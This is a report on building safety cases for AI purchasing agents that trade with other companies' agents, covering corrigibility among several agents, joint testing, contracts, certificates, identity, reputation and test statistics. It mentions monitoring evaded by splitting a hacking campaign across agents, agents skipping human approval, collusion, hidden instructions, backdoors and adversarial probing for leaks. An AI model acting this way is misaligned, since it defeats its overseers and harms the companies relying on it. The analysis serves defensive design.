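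The experiment assumed deliberate misuse, so it provides little evidence about whether agents would combine in this way by themselves. But such misuse has happened. Anderson recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group had Claude divide a cyber-espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks for other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the divided tasks even though every agent ran on Anthropic's own model.

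A second result needs no adversary. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to let people oversee it and shut it down. They begin with one agent that can act at once, wait for a person to approve or block the action, or shut itself off. The agent is unsure how much good the action would do. It expects a benefit of μ, with a normally distributed uncertainty of standard deviation σ. The person sometimes makes the wrong decision, and does so more often as a number β increases. The agent is corrigible, meaning that it waits, when

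|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

If σ and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects a benefit of 0.4 will wait, because the overseer might stop it from doing harm. An agent that expects 0.55 will act without asking, because it would lose more from a mistaken veto than it would gain from the check. A more reliable overseer has a lower β, which raises the limit, so the agent will wait in more cases.

Now suppose there are two such agents. Each expects a benefit of 0.4 from its own action, and the two actions together bring a bonus of 0.15. If one agent expects the other to act, its own action would add 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. That is over the limit, so it acts without asking, and the other agent can reason the same way. Although each would have waited if it were alone, both acting without approval is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent would gain by changing only its own choice.

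Agrawal and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with any number of agents if the benefits of the agents' actions add up and each agent, on its own, strictly prefers to wait. But even a slight departure from addition, such as the bonus of 0.15, can break this guarantee. Purchases by competing companies affect each other's prices and stock, so a developer would struggle to show that the benefits of those purchases add up.

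The failure result covers only two agents that choose at the same moment, receive the same payoff and know each other's fixed beliefs. A buyer and a seller have conflicting interests and know much less about each other. "Incorrigible" means only that at least one bad equilibrium exists, not that the agents will end up in it. The proof also does not establish that language-model agents make decisions by this calculation.

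Agrawal and colleagues also give a less formal example with competing interests, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each country scores 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. If only one acts, its country scores 4 and the other scores 2. Each system's better choice is therefore to do whatever it expects the other to do.

Two purchasing agents, each told to ask a manager before buying, might compete for the last batch of servers. If each expects the other to buy immediately, asking may mean losing the servers. A developer who tested one of these agents without a rival might record that it always asks. The developer should therefore state in the safety case whether the agent still asks when waiting could mean losing the purchase, or base the claim on software outside the model that blocks any purchase without approval.

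### What no participant can test or see

Reid and colleagues identify two gaps that arise when several organisations' agents share an environment. One, the joint evaluation gap, is that no participant can test the whole system, because each can inspect only its own agents. A company can test its agent by having it bargain with imitation sellers or copies of itself, but the results then depend on the company's guesses about how other companies build their agents.

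A deployer can record everything its own agent does and still miss the wider pattern, which is the population-scale monitoring gap. In the server shortage, each company's log would contain only a few holds, some rising quotes and a purchase. Someone would have to add up the holds across all 200 companies to see the false demand.

For the first gap, Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory joint testing in a shared environment where participants enter their real agents. The company would then test against the sellers' own agents, pursuing their owners' goals, instead of relying on guesses about sellers. That matters most for hazards such as silent collusion and deceptive bargaining, which arise when the parties want different things. If the tests ran long enough, they could also reveal feedback loops like the one in the server example before anyone spent real money.

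Joint testing soon becomes a large task. Twenty participants make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and an update to one agent changes 19 of the pairs. The organisers would have to test a sample and repeat the tests as agents changed. A safety case could use the results only for the agents and versions that took part.

Shared incident reporting helps with the monitoring gap by making rare failures easier to notice. Suppose a misunderstanding between agents leads to a bad contract in one of every 1,000 purchases, and 50 companies each make 100 purchases a month. Each company has about a 90% chance of seeing no bad contracts that month. Together, the companies should see about five, which may be enough for someone to recognise a common cause.

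However, people can report only the harm they notice, and buyers may not notice silent price-matching. Someone would have to monitor transactions across the market to find it. Giving every participant a live feed of quotes could make collusion easier, as the public price list did in Anthropic's experiment, so the detailed records should go only to the monitor, and participants should receive only warnings and summaries.

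Reid and colleagues propose these remedies for federated environments, where participants have accepted common rules. In an open environment, no platform mediates between the agents, so nobody is responsible for monitoring the market or can see enough of it to do so. Volunteers could pool their observations and look for statistical signs of trouble in partial data, but the methods are at an early stage.

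### Who could argue that the whole is safe

A platform operator is in the best position to write a safety case for a market, because it can decide which agents to admit, organise joint tests, monitor transactions and pause trading. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a market with many of these controls, including identities linked to legal owners, permanent activity records and circuit breakers that stop a failure from spreading. It would also give independent human overseers the authority to intervene. That is sensible, because an operator that earns a fee on each sale has a reason to keep trading open.

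Their proposal works partly by moving the agents' trading into a controlled environment, separate from the open internet, so the market would have the central authority that a virtual system lacks. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market is valuable only if agents can affect the outside world, and that every channel for doing so is also a route for harm. The purchasing agent must pay real money and order real servers, so it could never be fully separate.

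A consortium of developers, deployers and payment companies could agree on tests and share incident reports without owning a marketplace. Like the internet's standards body, it would have no power to compel anyone. Maier explains that major service providers still enforce the internet's standards to some extent, because they can refuse to carry traffic that breaks them. Payment companies could give a consortium similar leverage by declining transactions from agents that had not passed its tests. The consortium's safety case would cover dealings between members, and a company would still need a separate argument for sellers outside it.

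A regulator could require incident reports and records from companies that would never volunteer them. It could also decide who is liable, which is difficult when many agents contribute to one harm. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands", and Reid and colleagues point out that sometimes no contributor is decisive. In the server shortage, it would be hard to say which of the 200 buyers caused the price rise. British safety regulators normally leave the operator to make the safety case, but an open market has no operator, and many of its sellers may be in other countries.

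Stopping a failure that has spread across several platforms would be harder still. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought the operators together to plan for this, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted trading. Singapore AISI lists ecosystem monitoring, incident response and institutions for agents under societal resilience, in a separate chapter from the control of AI systems. That makes sense because no developer could supply them alone.

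Until someone takes on these jobs, a deployer can still make claims about its own contribution. The company could show from its logs that the purchasing agent holds stock with only one seller at a time and never passes one seller's quote to another. These claims are worthwhile, but they do not establish that the market is safe. If one of the 200 buyers stopped placing extra holds, apparent demand would fall only from 10,000 servers to 9,960. The company's safety case should therefore list the market-wide harm as a residual risk and name the tests and records needed to assess it.

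A safety case for the purchasing agent needs both boundaries, because a single seller or a pattern across the whole market can harm the company.

| | Assured autonomy | System-of-systems engineering |
|---|---|---|
| What lies inside the claim | One system within its operational design domain, and its response on leaving that domain | The whole, as far as someone has authority over it; in a virtual system, little more than each owner's part and any agreed interfaces |
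| How engineers model others | As part of the environment, with assumed limits or measured patterns of behaviour | As independent systems with their own purposes, which can join, leave or change |
| Who is accountable | The developer or operator of the one system | The manager of the whole, if there is one, and the owners of the parts; in a virtual system, nobody answers for the whole |
| What evidence counts | Proofs under stated assumptions, simulations, tests and recorded behaviour | Joint tests, checks on interfaces, shared incident reports and monitoring across the population |
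| How it fails with unknown counterparts | A counterpart goes beyond the assumed limits, and the agent may not notice | Harm arises between agents that nobody has tested together, and nobody can see the whole pattern or stop it |

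## Can a safety claim rest on what a counterpart promises?

When nobody can test all the agents in a market together, their owners can publish promises about how each agent behaves, and a safety case can build on those promises. Engineers already work this way with parts for cars and trains, and researchers have designed certificates that machines compare automatically when they connect. The method suits industries where manufacturers share a vocabulary and have little reason to deceive one another. On the open web, a buyer can at best confirm who owns some of the agents it meets, so a promise is most useful when something other than the seller's good faith backs it.

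### When two promises fit together

An assume-guarantee contract is a promise that a component will behave in a stated way as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Engineers write it as a pair (A, G), where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. A component fulfils the contract if G holds in every setting where A holds. When A is false, the contract allows the component to do anything.

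Suppose the purchasing agent needs up to 30 minutes to get a manager's approval for a quote. If the seller changed the price in the meantime, the agent might accept a figure that the manager had never seen. The two agents could have these contracts:

| | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent | Requests arrive on a standard form | Every quoted price stays open for 60 minutes |
| Purchasing agent | Every quoted price stays open for at least 30 minutes | The company buys only at prices a manager has approved |

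A marketplace can make the seller's assumption true by rejecting requests that are not in the expected form. The seller's guarantee then holds, so its price stays open for 60 minutes. The purchasing agent assumes only that the price stays open for 30 minutes, so its guarantee holds too.

If the seller's contract guarantees its prices for only 15 minutes instead of 60, the company loses its protection even though both agents fulfil their own contracts, because the purchasing agent's guarantee never covered prices that lapse so soon. Testing each agent against its own contract would not reveal the problem, so somebody has to compare the two contracts.

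The seller's agent in this example relies on the marketplace, not on the buyer. Often each side relies on the other, so each guarantee must imply the other side's assumption:

G₁ ⇒ A₂ and G₂ ⇒ A₁

Even when each agent promises exactly what the other assumes, the promises may not guarantee the outcome. Suppose the purchasing agent promises to pay once the seller has shipped, and the seller's agent promises to ship once the buyer has paid. Both agents can keep these promises without the buyer ever paying or the seller ever shipping.

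Circular reliance is valid under the extra condition that each side keeps its guarantee at the first step without relying on the other, and at each later step as long as the other has kept its own guarantee at every earlier step. For example, two agents could promise in this way not to pass on each other's confidential information. The first agent to break the promise would do so when the other had kept it at every earlier step, which its contract forbids. So if both fulfil their contracts, neither will leak the other's information.

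This argument works for promises that something will never happen, because a breach has a definite first moment, but not for a promise to pay or ship eventually. In that case, either someone has to go first or the buyer can pay into escrow, where a third party holds the money until the goods arrive. The buyer can then pay without waiting for the shipment, and the seller can ship knowing the money is there.

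### Certificates that machines compare when they connect

Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute, applied this reasoning to machines from different manufacturers that connect in the field. Their conditional safety certificates are machine-readable, and the guarantees in them depend on conditions that the machines check when they connect. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2015) describes how the certificates work.

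During development, safety experts or an authorised body check the system's safety argument by hand and issue the certificate, which lists several guarantees ranked from best to worst. Each guarantee can depend on demands, which are safety properties that partner systems must provide. It can also depend on runtime evidence, meaning yes-or-no checks made during use, such as whether the temperature is within limits. A formula built from "and" and "or" shows which combinations of demands and evidence are enough for each guarantee.

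Schneider and colleagues illustrate the method with a tractor and a round baler, a machine that gathers rows of cut crop into bales. The baler can control the tractor that pulls it, including its speed and steering. An optional scanner on the front of the tractor measures the crop ahead so that the baler can choose the best speed and path. When a bale is full, the baler stops the tractor and ejects it. One serious hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself during that stop, when someone might be standing nearby.

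The baler's manufacturer knows how to send commands to any tractor that follows the industry's communication standard, but not how safely a given tractor responds. The products then on sale worked only with pairs of machines that their manufacturers had analysed together. Analysing every combination of tractor, baler and scanner in advance was not feasible.

The required protection depends on where the farmer is working. The farm machinery safety standard grades it by performance level, and level d is stricter than level c. Schneider and colleagues assume that bystanders near housing are exposed to the hazard for 1% to 10% of operating time, which calls for level d. Elsewhere the figure is 0.1% to 1%, and level c is enough. They describe three ranks of guarantee for the baler. With simplified conditions, its certificate might look like this:

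| Rank | What the baler may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full automation anywhere | The tractor guarantees level d protection against starting by itself |
| 2 | Full automation away from housing | The tractor guarantees level c, and a position check confirms that no housing is near |
| 3 | No automated steering and no starting from a standstill | None |

When the farmer couples the machines and starts the baling program, the evaluation begins with the systems that depend on no others, such as the scanner. Each passes its results upwards until the baling program can work out its own guarantee. Suppose the tractor's certificate offers only level c. The demand for rank 1 fails, but the satellite position shows that the field is remote, so rank 2 applies. If the farmer then drives towards a village, the position check fails and the baler drops to rank 3. A failed demand limits what the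 machine can do but does not make it unsafe, as long as the position check is reliable, which Schneider and colleagues assume for the example.

The alternative would be to design for the worst tractor in the most crowded place and accept the restrictions everywhere. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) regard avoiding such worst-case assumptions as a main benefit of the approach. But they also explain that combining safe systems does not guarantee a safe whole, so one system has to direct the others and carry responsibility while they cooperate. In the farm example, the manufacturers agree that the baling program takes this role, and its manufacturer answers for the combination. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have no such lead system, because neither company would let the other's agent take charge of the negotiation.

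### From a certificate to a full safety record

Schneider and colleagues see the certificates as a first, limited version of a digital dependability identity. This is a machine-readable record of what makes a system dependable or not, including how faults spread through it, what it requires of other systems, and the argument and evidence for its safety. The manufacturer produces the record during design, issues it on release and maintains it throughout the system's life. A registry would let other manufacturers check whether their products could safely connect to the system, and learn of changes that might require them to modify those products. A company on the open web has no similar way to learn of changes to sellers' agents.

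A certificate gives a partner only the conclusion of a safety argument. In *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) argue that this is not enough and that systems should be able to inspect each other's assurance cases while they run. (An assurance case is like a safety case but can also cover properties such as security.) The metamodel in the title is a standard format that links each claim to its evidence and to defined terms, so that software can re-evaluate the case when the evidence changes. Wei and colleagues do not expect machines to redo the underlying hazard analysis or testing by themselves, because that work needs people.

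Inspecting a counterpart's reasoning is riskier for a language-model agent than for a tractor, because a seller could hide instructions to the buyer's agent in its safety case, just as it could in a price quote. Barrett and colleagues, whose RobotCorp exercise tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case, warn that an AI system could also make a case so complex that the person deciding cannot understand it. A purchasing agent would be safer if it read only a few fixed fields signed by an independent issuer and left the full argument to that issuer's staff.

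The farm example is an illustration, not a report of machines in service, and practical evidence for the method is limited. In the 2024 overview, after more than ten years of work on the certificates, Schneider and colleagues still called the lack of shared formats and protocols a significant obstacle. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, which introduces the method to practitioners, says the method had previously been available mainly in scientific publications.

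### Certifying a part before anyone knows its setting

Car and railway suppliers have an older and simpler way to make a safety claim about a part whose final use they do not know. ISO 26262, a safety standard for electronic systems in cars, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". A chip manufacturer, for example, may not know which cars will use its processor. It writes down its assumptions, including that another component will restart the processor if it stops responding, and argues that the processor is safe if they hold. The carmaker must then check each assumption against its own design. If one is false, someone has to change the processor or the car, or show that the difference is harmless.

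Under the EN 50129 standard, railway suppliers provide their equipment with safety application conditions, which are rules the railway must follow for the supplier's safety claim to hold. A condition might require staff to inspect a signalling unit every six months.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that frontier AI developers give customers component safety cases. Each case would state the conditions under which its claim holds and what the customer must do to meet them. It would also describe how the model can fail or be attacked, so that customers do not have to discover this themselves. It would include capability test results for a named configuration, so that customers could judge how capable an adversary their own controls must withstand.

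The RobotCorp exercise shows why a developer's internal safety case is a poor substitute. Google DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight. As Barrett and colleagues put it, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The claim's threshold for harm was also too high for RobotCorp. Barrett and colleagues took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep its losses from faulty code below $10 million. The claim could therefore hold even if a model caused a hundred times more damage than RobotCorp would accept.

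A component case would be easiest to reuse if it showed that the model could not cause the harm in any setting, but Barrett and colleagues expect such arguments to fail for the most capable models. An argument that the model is too well aligned to cause harm would be just as easy to reuse, but they know of no such argument. The remaining claims depend on controls the customer must build.

For the purchasing agent, a developer might report how often the model revealed a confidential price limit in tests against specified kinds of sellers. The claim could be conditional on the deployer keeping each seller's conversation separate, which the deployer can do and prove to an auditor. A condition that sellers must not try to manipulate the agent would be useless, because the sellers have never agreed to it. A railway company accepts its supplier's conditions when it buys the equipment, but a developer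 has no such agreement with the agents its model will meet.

### Vocabulary, issuers and agents that change

Conditional certificates require a shared vocabulary, an issuer that everyone trusts, and partners that match their certificates. These requirements are easier to meet in agriculture than in an open market for AI agents.

Manufacturers can agree on what it means for a tractor to start by itself from a standstill and test for it, but two agents that use the same form for quotes can still read its fields differently. Reid and colleagues suggest that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before a deal becomes binding, so that their owners can compare them. This could catch a disagreement about price, quantity or delivery. A testable definition of bargaining in good faith would be much harder to write.

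Anyone who certifies agents would have to examine the model, its instructions and tools, and the software around them. They would also have to choose which counterparts to test the agent with, and the agent may behave differently with others. If the seller pays for the examination, the certifier has a reason to be lenient.

The hardest condition to secure is that an agent matches its certificate, partly because of incentives. The main concern with a tractor and baler is faulty equipment, since neither machine gains at the other's expense, whereas a seller can profit if a buyer relies on a false certificate. The performance levels for farm machinery measure protection against faults, and there is no reason to expect a similar scale to measure resistance to the temptation to cheat.

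Yes-or-no conditions also suit language models poorly. Suppose tests show that a seller's agent passes on a buyer's confidential information in one of every 1,000 negotiations. A certificate might record the demand for confidentiality as met. Over 100 independent negotiations, however, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Schneider and colleagues suggest in the 2024 overview that future certificates could calculate with probabilities. That would account for the accumulated risk, but the rate of one in 1,000 might change with the population of agents, as Grok's rule-breaking did in the simulated towns.

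Some promises about agents could still work well in a certificate. For example, a seller could guarantee that its order system refuses any invoice above the accepted price. Ordinary software can enforce that rule whatever the language model writes, and an issuer can test it. The more a guarantee can be enforced and tested in this way, the less the buyer has to trust the model behind the agent.

### Who owns an agent, what it runs and how it behaves

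A seller's agent could have a verified owner, run the software its owner claims, and still cheat. The buyer needs different evidence for the agent's owner, its software and its conduct.

| What the buyer wants to know | Possible evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent | A credential that links it to a verified person or company | Which software it runs and whether its owner is honest |
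| Which software it runs | Signed software releases; attestation by the computer's hardware | Whether that software behaves well with this buyer |
| How it will behave | Tests, reputation, a safety certificate | Its conduct when the stakes, the counterparts or the software change |

#### Identity

An agent can prove its identity with a digital credential that an issuer has signed and anyone can check. Some schemes let the holder prove one fact without revealing the details, so a buyer can show that it has enough money for a purchase without showing how much it has. Agents can also identify themselves in the headers of web requests, even on sites that do not require it.

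Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer of agent credentials to Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues certificates for secure websites and became almost universal. The comparison is encouraging about cost and speed, but it also shows the limits of verifying identity. A website certificate confirms only that a visitor has reached the right web address, so a fraudulent shop can have a valid one.

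Withdrawing a credential is harder than issuing it. If no central provider is in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to tell them it is no longer valid. Current systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for an agent that runs for months. Even so, a seller with a 24-hour credential could keep using it for most of a day after the issuer discovered a fraud.

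A reliable identity still gives the buyer someone to complain to or sue. It also makes it harder for an owner to cheat under one name and return under another.

#### Attestation and silent updates

Attestation lets a computer prove what software it has loaded. Its hardware produces a signed record containing a fingerprint of the software, and the other party compares that fingerprint with the one for a version it trusts. Reid and colleagues recommend a simpler method, in which publishers sign the tools they release so that an agent can check where a tool came from before using it.

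A useful fingerprint of a seller's agent would have to cover the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory. Many companies use a model that runs on the developer's computers, so the developer would have to provide part of the proof. The agent's memory would be even harder to cover because it changes with every conversation.

Even a complete match shows only that two pieces of software are the same. In Emergence World, two agents with the same model, name and role behaved differently in different towns, and only the one whose home had been set on fire began stealing. The trusted version may also have a hidden flaw. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a small fraction of the data used to fine-tune a model. This planted a back door that survived later training and leaked confidential information with a success rate above 80%. Attestation would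 confirm that an agent was running the poisoned model without detecting the back door.

Attestation would be most valuable for detecting silent updates, in which a developer changes a model without changing the product's name. The seller may not know about the change either, so even an honest seller could present an outdated certificate. In the RobotCorp exercise, the safety claim lasted three months and applied to a specific configuration. A move from Gemini 2.5 to a later version would have required new validation before the agent could add code to the company's products again.

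An issuer could apply the same rule to sellers' agents, but if a seller updated its agent every 30 days and each retest took 14 days, the agent would spend nearly half its time without a valid certificate. The issuer could exempt small changes, but it would then need evidence that those changes did not affect the certified behaviour.

#### Reputation and fake identities

Reputation is evidence about behaviour itself, because it records how an agent has treated others. Project NANDA at MIT, for example, is building a registry that would combine reports on an agent's accuracy, timeliness and past incidents. But Reid and colleagues explain that an agent can inflate its reputation by registering several identities that praise one another, which is called a Sybil attack.

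Moltbook shows how misleading a count of identities can be. It had more than 1.5 million registered agents and roughly 17,000 known owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Most of the accounts may have done very little. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than 4 million Moltbook posts and found about 185,000 active agents, around 12% of the registered total. If the known owners ran all the active agents, each would still have had about 11 on average. The two counts come from different investigations, so these ratios are rough.

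A company may have good reasons to run 1,000 copies of one agent, so having many agents is not evidence of fraud. The copies become a danger when a reputation system counts them as independent sources. The system could combine all the reports from one verified owner, so that 88 favourable reviews from the same person would count as one. This requires a reliable link between agents and owners. Reid and colleagues mention official documents, telephone numbers and credit cards as ways to verify people, but say these checks are not easy to scale. A determined cheat could also recruit real people or set up several companies.

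Genuine reviews can mislead too. When language models summarise reports about an agent, they tend to give praise more weight than criticism. A seller can also behave well until the stakes make cheating worthwhile. Suppose a seller's agent completes 99 honest sales of $100 each and then takes $20,000 for servers it never sends. Before the last sale, its record is perfect but covers only $9,900. A purchasing agent could reduce this risk by limiting its first large order to an amount close to the sales in the seller's record.

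According to Reid and colleagues, no reputation system in use by August 2026 both resisted fake identities and gave participants enough reason to report bad experiences. An agent could use reputation to choose between sellers, but it would be unwise for a safety case to rely on reputation alone to support a claim about a $20,000 purchase.

#### Promises with a penalty

A buyer can sometimes make a seller's promise credible without knowing how the seller's agent works. Reid and colleagues suggest "commitment devices", such as software contracts that carry out an agreed action automatically. A seller might deposit $2,000 that goes to the buyer if the servers it sold arrive late. The buyer then has to trust the deposit service and the proof of delivery, which are easier to examine than another company's agent.

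A penalty works only if someone can recognise the breach. A late delivery is easy to detect, but a buyer may never find out that a seller told a competitor the buyer's price limit. Payment also does not undo every harm. If a missing server stops a factory for a week, a $2,000 penalty may cover very little of the loss.

### Voluntary standards and the agents outside them

In an open environment, nobody can require every agent to carry a credential, so credentials depend on voluntary standards. Competing farm machinery manufacturers have agreed on guidelines for how their machines communicate, which is somewhat encouraging. Payment companies have also begun to build the infrastructure. Visa and Stripe launched payment services for agents around the same time as Mastercard's Agent Pay.

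Each company that joins a standard makes it more useful to the others. A seller gains access to buyers that insist on verified counterparts, and a buyer gains more sellers to choose from. The companies can learn which checks work before a regulator requires any of them, and a deployer that joins early can influence the rules.

The main objection is that many agents will stay outside the credential system. Reid and colleagues describe coverage in such an environment as "incomplete by construction". A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to others, and people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. Large suppliers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google may also adopt incompatible versions of the same standard. Dishonest owners have the most to lose from verification, so their agents are probably overrepresented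 among those outside the system.

Partial coverage does not defeat every safety claim. A company can treat a missing credential as the baler treats a failed demand, by allowing its agent to do less. The purchasing agent might have these ranks:

| Rank | What the purchasing agent may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept offers of up to $20,000 | Verified owner, current certificate for the order system, and payment through escrow |
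| 2 | Accept offers of up to $2,000 | Verified owner and payment through escrow |
| 3 | Collect quotes on a standard form for an employee to consider | None |

Rank 3 has to be safe with any seller, because the agent will meet the least trustworthy sellers at that level. The agent must therefore have no access to the company's maximum price there, and software outside the model must prevent it from accepting an offer. The $2,000 limit in rank 2 should apply to each verified owner, not each agent. Otherwise a seller with ten identities could collect ten orders worth $20,000 in total without meeting the conditions for rank 1.

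The company should check the conditions again right before the agent accepts an offer, because a seller's certificate could expire during a long negotiation, just as the procurement agent's spending limit changed in the marketplace example. Unlike the baler, which can drop to a lower rank at any moment, the purchasing agent cannot withdraw from a contract just because the seller loses its certificate the next day.

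With this arrangement, low coverage makes the agent less useful but doesn't make the claim about its own purchases false. If only four sellers in ten meet the conditions for rank 1, an employee has to handle any large order from the other six. If an unverified seller offers the same $20,000 order for 15% less, the company gives up $3,000 by refusing, so a manager may decide to relax the rules. The safety case should identify who is allowed to do so and what evidence they would need.

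Certificates protect much less against harms that spread across a market. Unverified agents can drive up prices or create a false shortage even if the purchasing agent never deals with them. Verified agents can fix prices with one another while keeping every promise in their certificates. Preventing that would take a promise about how the agents behave as a group, which no single owner can make.

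## What can tests before deployment show about counterparts that do not yet exist?

A company that cannot rely on sellers' promises can still test its purchasing agent before release. Good tests support a precise claim about how the agent behaves with the sellers' agents used in the tests and others like them. They are much weaker evidence of how it will behave with agents that other developers have yet to build, and running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem. How much the problem matters depends on what the company wants to claim.

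### Three claims that sound alike

"The agent does not reveal its price limit to sellers" could be any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | The agent is safe with every possible counterpart | A proof, or a limit that holds whatever the counterpart sends |
| Class | The agent is safe with every counterpart that fits a stated description | An argument that covers the whole class, and a way to check that a counterpart belongs to it |
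| Average | The agent's failure rate over a population is below a stated figure | A representative sample of encounters, and a reason to expect the population to stay the same |

A single failed test refutes a safety claim about all counterparts, but tests can never prove one, because a seller's agent can always send a message that nobody has tried. Such a claim is realistic only where the seller's behaviour makes no difference, for example when software outside the model enforces a budget.

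A claim about a class of counterparts is easier to support if the description of the class limits what the agent will receive. For example, if sellers can send only a price, a quantity and a delivery date, a developer could analyse every possible message.

Testing is best suited to an average claim, because such a claim allows for some failures. But readers can easily mistake it for a stronger claim. If a developer reports that none of 50 sellers' agents obtained the price limit, the result is evidence about an average over sellers like those 50, not about sellers in general.

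### What 3,000 clean tests support

Suppose the company draws 3,000 test negotiations at random from the population its agent will meet, and the agent never reveals its price limit. If the true failure rate is p and the negotiations are independent, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that the agent leaks its limit in at most about one negotiation in 1,000. At that maximum rate, an agent that handles 10,000 negotiations a year would leak its limit about ten times a year.

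Tests before deployment can predict an agent's reliability only if they match real use. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), testers have to generate each case with the same probability as it has in operation. Engineers call these probabilities the operational profile. A purchasing agent's operational profile includes the sellers' agents, and nobody has a full count of those agents.

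The tests must also be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. They instead include the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation.

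Related tests seriously weaken the evidence for the purchasing agent. If its 3,000 negotiations involve only 30 sellers' agents, each of which either always extracts the price limit or never does, the 100 negotiations with each agent count as one observation. With 30 observations instead of 3,000, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 9.5%.

Even a perfect sample describes only the population it came from. Statisticians measure the difference between two populations by their total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any set of encounters. A distance of 0.05 could mean, for instance, that encounters of a kind missing from the tests have replaced 5% of the old ones. The failure rate after deployment then has this limit:

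failure rate in deployment ≤ failure rate in the tested population + total variation distance

With the figures above, the limit is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%, because the agent might fail in every new encounter. Ten times as many clean tests would lower the limit only to 5.01%. To keep it below 1%, the company would need to show that the populations differ by less than 0.009, and it cannot measure that difference when one of the populations does not exist yet.

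The true failure rate may be far below 5.1%, since many new sellers will be harmless. But to claim a lower figure, the company needs some reason to think that its agent will cope with new sellers, and the 3,000 tests do not provide one.

### How many kinds of seller have the tests missed?

If the population of sellers' agents is fixed, the company can roughly estimate the chance that its next encounter will bring a new type of agent. It can use the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The company sorts its test encounters by type of agent, counts the types that appear exactly once, and divides that count by the total number of encounters. If there are 40 such types in 1,000 encounters, the chance is about 4%.

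To see why, we can imagine that any one of the 1,000 encounters came last. Its type would have been new only if no other encounter in the sample shared it, which is true of exactly 40 encounters.

The estimate covers types that already existed during the tests but did not appear in them. If a developer releases a popular new model the next day, the true chance of meeting something new could be far above 4%. The estimate also depends on how the company defines a type. If it sorts sellers' agents by underlying model, it may find few types that appear only once, but if it also distinguishes their instructions and tools, almost every agent may be its own type.

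The company can still use the estimate to check whether the population has changed. In the next 1,000 encounters, it should expect about 40 with types missing from the first sample. If it counts 90, the population has probably shifted, and the company should test with the new agents. This check would miss a new agent that a seller disguises as an old one.

### When a seller looks for the failing case

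An average rate is informative only if sellers choose their messages without regard to the agent's weaknesses. If one opening message in 10,000 made the purchasing agent reveal its price limit, 3,000 random tests would have about a 74% chance of missing that message. The company's claim that the rate is at most 0.1% would still be true, because the average rate would be 0.01%.

A seller can keep trying openings until one works. If the agent runs on a publicly available model, the seller might do most of this in private, with its own copy. Once the seller finds an opening that works, it can use that opening in every negotiation, so the failure rate with that seller is 100%. The seller could also share the opening with others.

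For a company that expects such sellers, the useful measure is how much effort it takes to find a failure. Random sampling does not measure that, so the company needs tests in which somebody tries to make the agent fail.

### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Software engineers met the basic statistical problem long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for airliners. They asked what an observer with no earlier knowledge could conclude after software had run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it survives a further time t is

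t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An observer would need to watch it run safely for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had a 50% chance of running safely for another billion.

Someone with good reason to trust the software beforehand could test it for less time, but their conclusion would then depend mostly on that prior confidence. Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible sources of such confidence, including a good development process and formal proofs. They concluded that even a combination of these could not justify confidence that software meets the most extreme reliability requirements. They also warned that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to predict it in one environment from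 tests in another.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at that work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests. This helps the company because it can probably tolerate far more failures than an airline. If an overpayment costs at most a few hundred dollars, a failure rate of 0.1% may be acceptable, and the company can afford to run 3,000 test negotiations.

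Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and the method of detecting failures can be trusted. For the purchasing agent, another language model might check each transcript for leaks. If it misses one leak in five at random, the 0.1% bound rises only to about 0.125%. But if it never notices when the agent reveals its price limit through the pattern of its offers, the clean record is no evidence about that kind of leak.

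### Simulated sellers

The cheapest counterpart for a test is a simulated one, usually a language model told to act as a seller. Researchers have most carefully checked simulations of human customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulators were more uniform and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and pushed back less when a conversation went wrong.

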